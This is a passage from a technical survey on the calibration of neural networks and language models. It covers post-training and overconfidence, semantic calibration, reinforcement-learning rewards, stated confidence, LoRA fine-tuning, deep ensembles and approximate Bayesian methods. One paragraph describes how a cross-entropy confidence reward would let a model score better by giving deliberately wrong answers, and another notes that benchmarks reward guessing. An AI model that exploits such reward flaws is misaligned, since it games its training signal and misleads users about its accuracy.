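| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
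| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made every model more accurate and worse calibrated. On average it raised the ECE by 13 percentage points with the plain prompt, and the chat format added less than 3 more. The small Gemma model ended up with an ECE about equal to its error rate, which is what a model has when it is certain of every answer. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering all four options, but figures this high fit the chosen answer only.)

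The pretrained models may be even better calibrated than the table suggests. Nearly all the accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285, so the test probably used only about 285 questions. With ten bins and so few questions, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05.

### Tokens, meanings and stated confidence

When a model answers in its own words, its confidence can mean at least three things. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and answers "George Eliot" with probability 0.35, "It was George Eliot" with 0.25, "Mary Ann Evans" (Eliot's real name) with 0.2, and "Jane Austen" with 0.2. The probability of the first token depends on which wording the model uses. The probability of the correct meaning is 0.8, the sum over the three correct wordings. The model might also write that it is 95% sure, which may not match either probability.

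Cross-entropy directly trains only the probabilities of individual tokens that follow text from the training distribution. When a model generates a long text, it increasingly has to continue its own output. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare the entropy of generated text with the model's loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated, but entropy per token rises as the generated text gets longer. Among models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones accumulated this error about as fast as smaller ones. Good calibration on the next token of human text therefore doesn't carry over to long generated texts.

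### When the meaning is calibrated too

Nakkiran and colleagues measured how well calibrated language models are about the meaning of their answers, rather than the exact wording. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same, using a language model or simple text matching. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the prediction as correct if that group had the right meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia, other factual questions and mathematics, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters.

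Their explanation starts from the post-processing theorem for proper losses. Suppose that on questions where the most likely meaning has a confidence of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. The model's loss would then fall if it gave less probability to every wording of that meaning. But a language model can only make this change one token at a time. To multiply the odds of the meaning by $c$, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

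$$1 + (c - 1)\,g$$

and rescale the results to sum to 1. Here $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up with that meaning if it continues with that token. Going from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $c \approx 0.64$. A first token that leads to the meaning for certain gets a factor of 0.64, and one that never leads to it gets a factor of 1.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the correction if the model can compute $g$ from the first token onwards. This requires the model to predict the answer it is about to give, whether or not that answer is right. The account assumes that pretraining finds such easy improvements and that the test questions resemble part of the pretraining data.

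To test this account, researchers trained a small add-on to several Qwen2.5 models to predict, from a school mathematics problem alone, the distribution of each model's answers. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was well calibrated.

On this account, a model should also be miscalibrated when it reasons in writing before answering, because it usually can't predict its answer in advance. Pretrained models did become miscalibrated when they reasoned first on mathematics problems, but they were underconfident. On many school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, though it made up well under 100% of the samples. If the right answer appears in 60% of the samples for every question, choosing the most common answer gives 100% accuracy with only 60% confidence.

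### Calibrated models that state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar argument to explain why pretrained models produce plausible falsehoods. Let $A$ be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Let $\hat{p}(A)$ be the model's total probability for that set and $p(A)$ the true share of such responses in the training distribution. Multiplying the model's probabilities for $A$ by $s$, and rescaling, changes the expected cross-entropy by

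$$-p(A) \log s + \log\bigl(1 - \hat{p}(A) + s\,\hat{p}(A)\bigr)$$

At $s = 1$ the slope of this expression is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. If the two terms differ, some small rescaling lowers the loss. Training that reaches a local minimum should therefore make them equal, provided the model can represent the rescaling.

This condition is much weaker than a low ECE because it concerns a single threshold. A model that gives every possible response the same probability satisfies it. But Kalai and colleagues show that it still makes some errors unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should state a false date for at least about 20% of birthdays.

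A model that has no information about someone's birthday can still be calibrated by giving each date a probability of 1/365. If it has to name a date, it will almost always be wrong, even though none of its probabilities was too high. A confidently worded false statement therefore does not prove that the token probabilities behind it are overconfident.

### Why rewards can undo calibration

Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those with a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a check of the answer or from a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. Suppose that answer $k$ to a question is correct with probability $q_k$, given everything the model can infer, and that the model gives this answer with probability $p_k$. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

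$$\sum_k p_k q_k$$

This is linear in the $p_k$, so the best policy always gives the answer with the largest $q_k$. If two answers are correct with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, giving each with its own probability earns 0.52 on average, but always giving the first earns 0.6. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also concludes that overconfidence is to be expected, because such a reward targets accuracy and isn't a proper scoring rule.

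Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state a version of this for whole responses. They propose that every optimum puts all the probability on one response, which is too strong because a model that varies between several correct responses does equally well. They also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training, in a model that had already been post-trained.

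Nakkiran and colleagues separated the effect of the loss from that of the rest of post-training by comparing three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example responses with cross-entropy were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further to favour preferred responses over rejected ones using a loss that is not proper, was significantly miscalibrated.

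Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. Much of the error in those models, as in the image networks of 2017, came from logits that were too large by a common factor. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature scaling can't correct.

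The way models are evaluated adds to the problem. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who optimizes for them has reason to train models to guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right exceeds $t$.

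Reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy calibration, because a reward can contain a proper loss. In the method of *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model writes a confidence $r$ next to its answer and receives

$$\text{reward} = a - (r - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability $q$, the expected reward is highest at $r = q$, where it equals $q^2$. The model therefore gains both from choosing the likeliest answer and from stating the right confidence.

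*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if cross-entropy replaced the squared error in this reward, a model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer. An answer that is right half of the time, given with the correct confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy, although calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remained high. Ma and colleagues, however, found that the method reduced accuracy on competition mathematics. They therefore rewarded the tokens of the answer and the confidence statement separately, which lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning.

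### Confidence stated in words

Without such training, neither cross-entropy nor an ordinary reward ties a stated percentage to the model's accuracy. A pretrained model learns which percentages people write in similar texts. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Scale AI asked several OpenAI reasoning models for a confidence with each answer. The December 2024 version of o1 averaged 93% confidence and 8% accuracy. The later o3 was better calibrated but still far too confident, averaging 55% confidence and 20% accuracy.

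*BAS* (2026) reports similar results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The ECE of stated confidences was typically between 60% and 90%, and isotonic regression on held-out questions reduced it to a few per cent. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models, so overconfidence is probably lower on everyday questions.

Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models the same answers, either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, it was on average 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. When they gave verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high", which were converted to numbers, the difference was 27 points. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the ECE by 18 points for percentages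 and 26 points for verbal ratings, without retraining.

### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Developers also adapt language models to narrow tasks by training them on a few thousand labelled examples or fewer. The loss is usually still cross-entropy, but the model now sees each example several times and can fit all of them. Language models become overconfident under these conditions, as image networks did.

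*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) compares two ways of using a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer commonsense questions. With a few solved examples in the prompt and no further training, the model was well calibrated but often wrong. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it was more accurate but overconfident in its wrong answers. The model's size and architecture were practically the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

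*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) found that calibration error rose with each pass through the training data, as the model became more confident in its wrong predictions. On the smallest datasets, the model overfitted before it had learned much that carried over to new questions. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also describes overconfidence as worst after fine-tuning on small datasets, and *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) still addresses the same problem. Both papers treat the added weights as uncertain to reduce overconfidence.

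Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations lies between pretraining and these narrow tasks, and the evidence on how it affects calibration is mixed. It did little harm in the Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues studied. But *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Olmo 2 on trivia questions after each stage of post-training and found that every stage, including supervised fine-tuning, worsened calibration.

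The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If a model gives the first token of a five-token name a probability of 0.2 and the others nearly 1, the average is 0.84, although the probability of the whole name is only about 0.2. Even pretrained models can look overconfident by this measure. When Tan and colleagues used pretrained models to score the post-trained models' answers, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.11 on the trivia questions but between 0.21 and 0.32 on SQuAD, another set of factual questions.

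## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different random initializations, so its confidence falls where the networks disagree. If two networks predict different classes for the same image, at least one is wrong, however confident both are. A single network's probabilities don't show this disagreement, and temperature scaling can't add that information. Averaging improves calibration if the networks are overconfident, but if they are already well calibrated, it can make the ensemble underconfident.

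### The algorithm and its first tests

Researchers had long combined neural networks to raise accuracy. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed using such ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Their method trains $M$ networks, five by default, with a proper loss such as cross-entropy. Each network has its own random initial weights and sees the whole training set in its own random order. For a new input, the ensemble's probability for class $k$ is the average

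$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

where $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability from network $m$. An optional step also trains each network on copies of the examples, altered slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This helped on handwritten digits, but on house numbers its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

Many older ensemble methods train each member on a bootstrap resample of the training set. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their ensembles worse. Each resample leaves out many of the training examples, and the networks already differ enough because of their random initialization and the random order of the training data.

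On ImageNet, they measured how the results changed with the number of networks:

| Networks | Error rate | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

Going from one network to two gave more than half of the total reduction in cross-entropy, and going to five gave almost 90% of it. These figures don't show how much calibration improved, since the lower error rate suggests that refinement error fell too.

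Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on digits and tested them on images of letters, for which every prediction is wrong. Adding members raised the ensemble's uncertainty about the letters, and it rose much faster than with dropout, which remained almost certain about some letters. Ovadia and colleagues later found that ensembles also had the best calibration on severely corrupted images.

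### Why averaging lowers confidence

No member gives any class a probability above its own confidence. Averaging over the members therefore gives

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} p_k^{(m)} \le \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

When a deep ensemble averages its members' predicted probabilities, its confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only if the same class is the most likely one for every member.

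A similar inequality holds for the loss. Because $-\log$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives, for the true class $y$,

$$-\log \Bigl( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} p_y^{(m)} \Bigr) \le \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} \bigl( -\log p_y^{(m)} \bigr)$$

The ensemble's cross-entropy never exceeds the average cross-entropy of its members, though it can exceed that of the best member. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) note in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that the ensemble improves on its members' average Brier score by exactly the variance of their predictions.

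Suppose three members give a photograph probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10 of showing a cat rather than a dog. The third member predicts "dog" with a confidence of 0.90, so the members' confidences average 0.947, but the ensemble predicts "cat" with a confidence of only 0.68. If the photograph shows a cat, the members' average loss is 0.79 and the ensemble's is 0.39. If it shows a dog, the losses are 2.57 and 1.14. If the third member had instead given "cat" a probability of 0.90, the ensemble's confidence would have been 0.947, the same as the members' average. The ensemble's confidence is therefore lower than the members' average only when they disagree about the most likely class.

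Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than their members, which matters for calibration too. If overconfidence means average confidence minus accuracy, then

$$\text{ensemble's overconfidence} = \text{members' overconfidence} - \text{fall in confidence} - \text{gain in accuracy}$$

where the members' overconfidence is an average over the members. The fall in confidence is never negative, and the gain in accuracy is usually positive. Averaging therefore brings overconfident members closer to calibration, at least until it overshoots. If the members are already calibrated, the ensemble becomes underconfident.

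### Calibrated members, underconfident ensemble

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a version of this for two classes. For a classifier that gives label 1 a probability of $p(X)$, they define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - p(X))^2 - p(X)(1 - p(X))\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is 0 or 1. This score is zero for a calibrated classifier, and it is lower for less confident classifiers with the same Brier score. The ensemble's score equals the members' average score minus twice the average variance of their predictions. If calibrated members differ at all, the ensemble's score is therefore below zero, so the ensemble can't be calibrated.

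Averaging the predictions of calibrated classifiers can make an ensemble underconfident. Suppose two calibrated classifiers choose between two equally common classes, always with a confidence of 0.8, and their errors are independent. They agree 68% of the time, and 94% of those shared predictions are correct because agreement is further evidence for the shared prediction. Averaging doesn't account for this evidence, so the confidence stays at 0.8. When they disagree, the average is 0.5. Overall, the ensemble's average confidence is 0.70, but its accuracy is 0.80. Real networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so the underconfidence is usually smaller.

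Rahaman and Thiery measured the effect with ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of temperature-scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

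Averaging lowered the ECE of the original, overconfident networks from 9.8% to 5.9%. But it raised the ECE of the temperature-scaled networks from 2.1% to 13.2%, and the gain of 7.6 percentage points in accuracy accounts for more than half of the increase. The ensemble of original networks must also have been underconfident on some predictions, because the gain in accuracy alone would have reduced its members' average overconfidence to at most 2.2 points, too little to account for all of the remaining 5.9%.

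Their correction averages the networks' probabilities first and then fits one temperature to the average. The best temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so the uncorrected ensembles were underconfident. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, a single network with temperature scaling still had a lower ECE than the corrected ensemble. But the ensemble had much lower cross-entropy, which must come from lower refinement error if the ECE figures reflect calibration error reasonably well.

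Rahaman and Thiery experimented mainly with scarce data, where training 30 networks is practical. They trained 18-layer ResNets on about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which tends to make networks underconfident. On test images with added noise, averaging their predictions raised accuracy from 59.4% to 64.6% but also raised the ECE from 6.6% to 15.1%. Temperature scaling after averaging lowered the ECE to 1.7%. Across their scarce-data experiments, as few as 50 validation images were enough to fit the temperature.

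Fitting one shared temperature for all the members by minimizing the loss of their average worked about as well. It left each member slightly overconfident, so that their average was nearly calibrated.

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *Something for (Almost) Nothing*, take the opposite approach to scarce data by making the members disagree more. They give each unlabelled image a different random label for each member, then train each member on its random labels and the real training set. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, these ensembles were better calibrated than ordinary ones. More disagreement should help only if the ordinary ensemble is still overconfident, so the method probably combines poorly with mixup.

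### Combining ensembles with softened labels

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, studied mixup and label smoothing on full datasets. Both methods soften the training labels, which lowers each network's confidence, and averaging their predictions lowers it further. The table gives results for ensembles of four Wide ResNets, in per cent.

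| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.7 | 0.8 | 82.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 97.1 | 6.2 | 83.9 | 9.4 |
| CAMixup | 97.0 | 1.9 | 83.7 | 5.2 |
| AugMix | 97.4 | 0.6 | 84.2 | 5.1 |

Mixup made the ensembles slightly more accurate but raised their ECE about eightfold on CIFAR-10 and more than fourfold on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing also harmed ensemble calibration on CIFAR-10, especially when the smoothing was strong.

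Wen and colleagues propose a correction, CAMixup, which applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy for each class on validation images. Hard classes such as cats and dogs received mixup in more than 80% of the passes, and easy ones such as cars and ships in less than 10%.

CAMixup worked best in BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method whose members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE from 1.8% to 6.4%, and CAMixup lowered it to 1.2%. In ensembles of separate networks, CAMixup reversed only part of the increase in ECE that mixup caused.

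AugMix alters the images but keeps their original labels, so it shouldn't lower confidence in the same way. Compared with standard training, it did not raise the ensemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 but did on CIFAR-100, so keeping the labels unchanged doesn't guarantee a well-calibrated ensemble.

The extra underconfidence can be useful when the test data differ from the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 9.8% with standard training, 8.0% with mixup and 4.4% with CAMixup.

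### One larger network instead

A single larger network might do as well as an ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues tried wider networks and found no improvement under medium or severe corruption, but Abe and colleagues found that ensembles had no remaining advantage over single networks that performed equally well on the original test data.

One test compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with a single wider 18-layer ResNet. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way. Both improved on a single small ResNet for largely the same images. The correlation between their per-image improvements was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

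Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on the original data because each member had become less certain. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, they disagreed about as much on the original data as on the shifted data. A single network also becomes less certain on shifted images, which weakens the argument by supporters of ensembles that disagreement gives a warning of unfamiliar data that no single network can give.

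Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with more than 200 single models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted data than single models with similar calibration on the original data. This doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who did not choose their wider networks to match the ensembles. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network that performs equally well is not always easy.

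*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that, for models with random features, an ensemble of $M$ models with $D$ features each predicts almost the same as one model with $MD$ features. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) shows that for a fixed total number of features, one large model has the lowest error if its weight penalty is optimally tuned, though ensembles of large enough models come close. These results concern prediction error and do not address calibration separately.

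The strongest counterevidence comes from language models trained on limited text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With carefully tuned weight decay, the loss of single models fell as size increased, towards a limit of 3.43 extrapolated from four sizes. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit as members were added was 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. So when data are limited, there may be no larger single model that matches the ensemble, at least with this training method.

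Ensembles worked better with more passes through the data and less weight decay than the best single model used. These changes lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27, although they made each member overfit more.

Kim and colleagues average the logits instead of the probabilities. The ensemble's loss still can't exceed the members' average loss, but its confidence can now exceed their average confidence. In the cat example, averaging the logits gives a confidence of 0.86 instead of 0.68.

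*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) examines how the comparison between an ensemble and a larger single model changes with model size. It defines the spread as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. An ensemble beats a larger single model when its spread exceeds the larger model's improvement in loss over the average member. Both quantities shrink as models grow, but the spread shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to $N^{-0.08}$ to $N^{-0.20}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

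Most of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' ensembles had a higher loss than a single model with the same total size or training compute. The gap generally narrowed as size increased, and the fitted curves predict that ensembles will eventually have a lower loss. For some model families, they already did on some specialized data, such as chess games and mathematical proofs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues say their results go against the conclusion of Abe and colleagues "in spirit".

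But a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated their small character-level models and the ensembles of them, which removed less than 1% of the loss that a perfect model could avoid. The ensembles' gains therefore seem to come almost entirely from refinement. Neither study of language models tested whether ensembles are better calibrated under shift than equally good single models, so that part of Abe and colleagues' argument still stands.

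### Members that start from the same pretrained weights

Pretraining a large model several times is expensive, so developers usually build ensembles by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this costs. They trained small models together for a number of steps $b$ out of a total of $T$, then let them continue separately with the data in different orders. Compared with fully independent training, the share of the spread that disappeared was about

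$$0.857 \left( \frac{b}{T} \right)^{0.445}$$

Ensemble members that share half of their training lose about 63% of the spread, and the formula predicts a loss of about 82% for members that share 90%. Pairs of models fine-tuned with LoRA had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained pairs that separated at the same point.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized agreement between ensemble members, which increased the spread of their predictions but also made each member worse, so the ensemble gained little. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) similarly reports that among ensembles of networks large enough to fit their whole training set, the better ones had less diverse predictions.

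Copies of one model can differ enough that ensembling them improves accuracy. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% with one copy, 38.8% with two, 40.4% with four and 40.6% with eight.

The evidence on calibration is less favourable to averaging. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), ensembles of LoRA members on a shared pretrained network were at least as accurate as ensembles of separate networks, and better calibrated. But in most experiments, a single LoRA model was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 separate networks, so LoRA itself probably produced much of the benefit. On easier datasets, adding members could make the ensemble underconfident.

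*C-LoRA* (2025) fine-tuned a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters on six commonsense tasks. Its method, which treats the added weights as uncertain, had a significantly lower ECE than a deep ensemble but slightly lower accuracy.

### The cost

*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that an ensemble's computation and memory requirements grow in proportion to the number of members. Five separate networks take five times as much computation to train as one, and every prediction requires running all five. For a developer who only needs better calibration on data like the training data, temperature scaling takes far less computation.

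Distillation, which trains one model to imitate others, can avoid an ensemble's extra computation at prediction time. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model the same size as each member on this text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinarily trained single model. It kept about 83% of the ensemble's improvement, but developers would still have to train all eight models first.

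## Approximate Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference averages predictions over all possible weights, giving more influence to those that fit the training data well, whereas a deep ensemble averages the predictions of a few separately trained networks. In principle, the Bayesian average corrects the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues found in logistic regression, which comes from treating one estimated weight vector as if it were exact. But nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, and the approximations differ greatly in how well they calibrate it.

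### Averaging over the posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. After seeing training data $D$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, and predictions are averages over it:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w), \qquad p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Ordinary training finds the peak of this posterior, so the network predicts with only the most probable set of weights. The negative log posterior is the total cross-entropy plus a term from the prior, and for a normal prior centred on zero that term is weight decay. With 50,000 examples and a weight decay strength of 0.0005, the matching prior variance is 1/(50,000 × 0.0005) = 0.04.

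The effect of averaging is easiest to see with two classes. Suppose that, across the posterior, the logit for some input is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The average probability is then approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The formula comes from replacing the logistic function with a rescaled cumulative normal distribution, whose average has an exact solution. With a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, the confidence is 0.88, whereas a single network with a logit of 4 would give 0.98.

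The square root acts like a temperature that differs between inputs. If the variance is only 0.5, the same mean logit gives a confidence of 0.97. Posterior averaging can therefore lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs, where plausible weights give different predictions, and leave it almost unchanged on familiar ones. Temperature scaling would lower confidence on both kinds of input.

### The Laplace approximation

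The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes how to apply it to a network that has already been trained. The method computes the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at the trained weights, then inverts it to get the covariance. The variance is small in directions where the loss rises steeply and large where the loss is nearly flat.

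For a network with a million weights, this matrix has a trillion entries. The crudest shortcut keeps only the diagonal and ignores all correlations between weights. Kronecker factorization represents each layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones, but ignores correlations between layers. A third shortcut treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Daxberger and colleagues recommend combining the last two. They found that the diagonal version performed much worse, and that including all layers often made the network underfit.

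All versions of the Laplace approximation leave out good solutions far from the trained weights. When a network assigns its training labels probabilities near 1, cross-entropy has almost no curvature. Most of the curvature then comes from the prior, so the approximation depends heavily on the prior variance. Developers usually tune this variance after training, much as they would a temperature.

### Variational inference, dropout and SWAG

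Variational inference learns an approximate posterior $q(w)$ during training. The usual choice is an independent normal distribution for each weight, with its own mean and variance. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\Bigl[-\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)\Bigr] + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the prior. At each step, the method draws weights from $q$, computes the loss and adjusts the means and variances. This doubles the number of parameters and ignores correlations between weights. Researchers also often multiply the divergence by a number below 1 because this improves predictions, although the result no longer approximates the true posterior.

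Dropout at test time averages predictions made with different units switched off and requires no new parameters. Researchers can interpret it as variational inference with a very restricted $q$, in which groups of weights are either present or zero. The developer chooses what share of units to switch off, so the amount of randomness doesn't come directly from the data.

SWAG, introduced in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), fits a normal distribution to the weights that SGD visits late in training, when it continues with a high learning rate. The method keeps running averages of each weight and its square and computes the variance from them, as *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) describes. If a weight takes the values 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, its mean is 1.0 and its variance is about 0.027. The full method also stores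 some copies of the weights to capture their main correlations. SWAG treats the visited weights as if they approximately followed the posterior, but their spread also depends on the learning rate.

### A common comparison

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods using a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on severely corrupted versions of its test images. The table gives the results in per cent. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so positive values mean overconfidence.

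| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Gap, clean | ECE, corrupted | Gap, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5 | 4.5 | +4.5 | 21.7 | +21.7 |
| Laplace, last layer | 92.4 | 4.0 | +4.0 | 20.3 | +20.3 |
| Variational inference | 89.8 | 4.6 | +4.6 | 26.8 | +26.8 |
| Dropout | 92.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 14.1 | +14.1 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 4.2 | −4.2 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 7.5 | +7.5 |
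| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0 | 9.9 | −9.9 | 8.2 | −8.2 |

Dropout had the lowest ECE on clean images and SWAG had the lowest on corrupted ones. SWAG did well under corruption partly because it was underconfident on clean images, and partly because its confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy, by 17 percentage points compared with 22. The single network's confidence fell by only 6 points while its accuracy fell by 24. Averaging several SWAG models made the predictions underconfident on both sets of images.

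In Seligmann and colleagues' experiments, the Laplace approximation hardly changed the network's calibration. They used the diagonal version, so this result probably understates what the method can do. When Daxberger and colleagues tested the version they recommend, it had the lowest ECE of all methods, including ensembles, on the original test images.

The poor result for variational inference also applies to only one version of the method. In earlier tests by Ovadia and colleagues, variational inference did much better on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the newer comparison, a variant that learns most of its uncertainty in a low-dimensional subspace had an ECE of 2.8% on severely corrupted images, though its accuracy on clean images was only 88.1%.

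The ranking of methods changed again when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks and tested them on natural shifts. Laplace was the best calibrated of the methods that approximate a single solution on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, but it tended to be overconfident on satellite and cell images. Ensembles of convolutional networks were clearly better calibrated than single models. Ensembling barely helped transformers that classified comments and product reviews, possibly because all members started from the same pretrained weights and stayed close together.

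### A bound on confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 far from its training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that uncertainty about the last layer alone is enough to prevent this in a two-class network.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that the earlier layers compute, and let the last layer's weights have a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit then has mean $\mu \cdot \phi$ and variance $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$. Far from the data, both the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio levels off. Using the approximation for the average probability, the limiting confidence is at most

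$$\sigma\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

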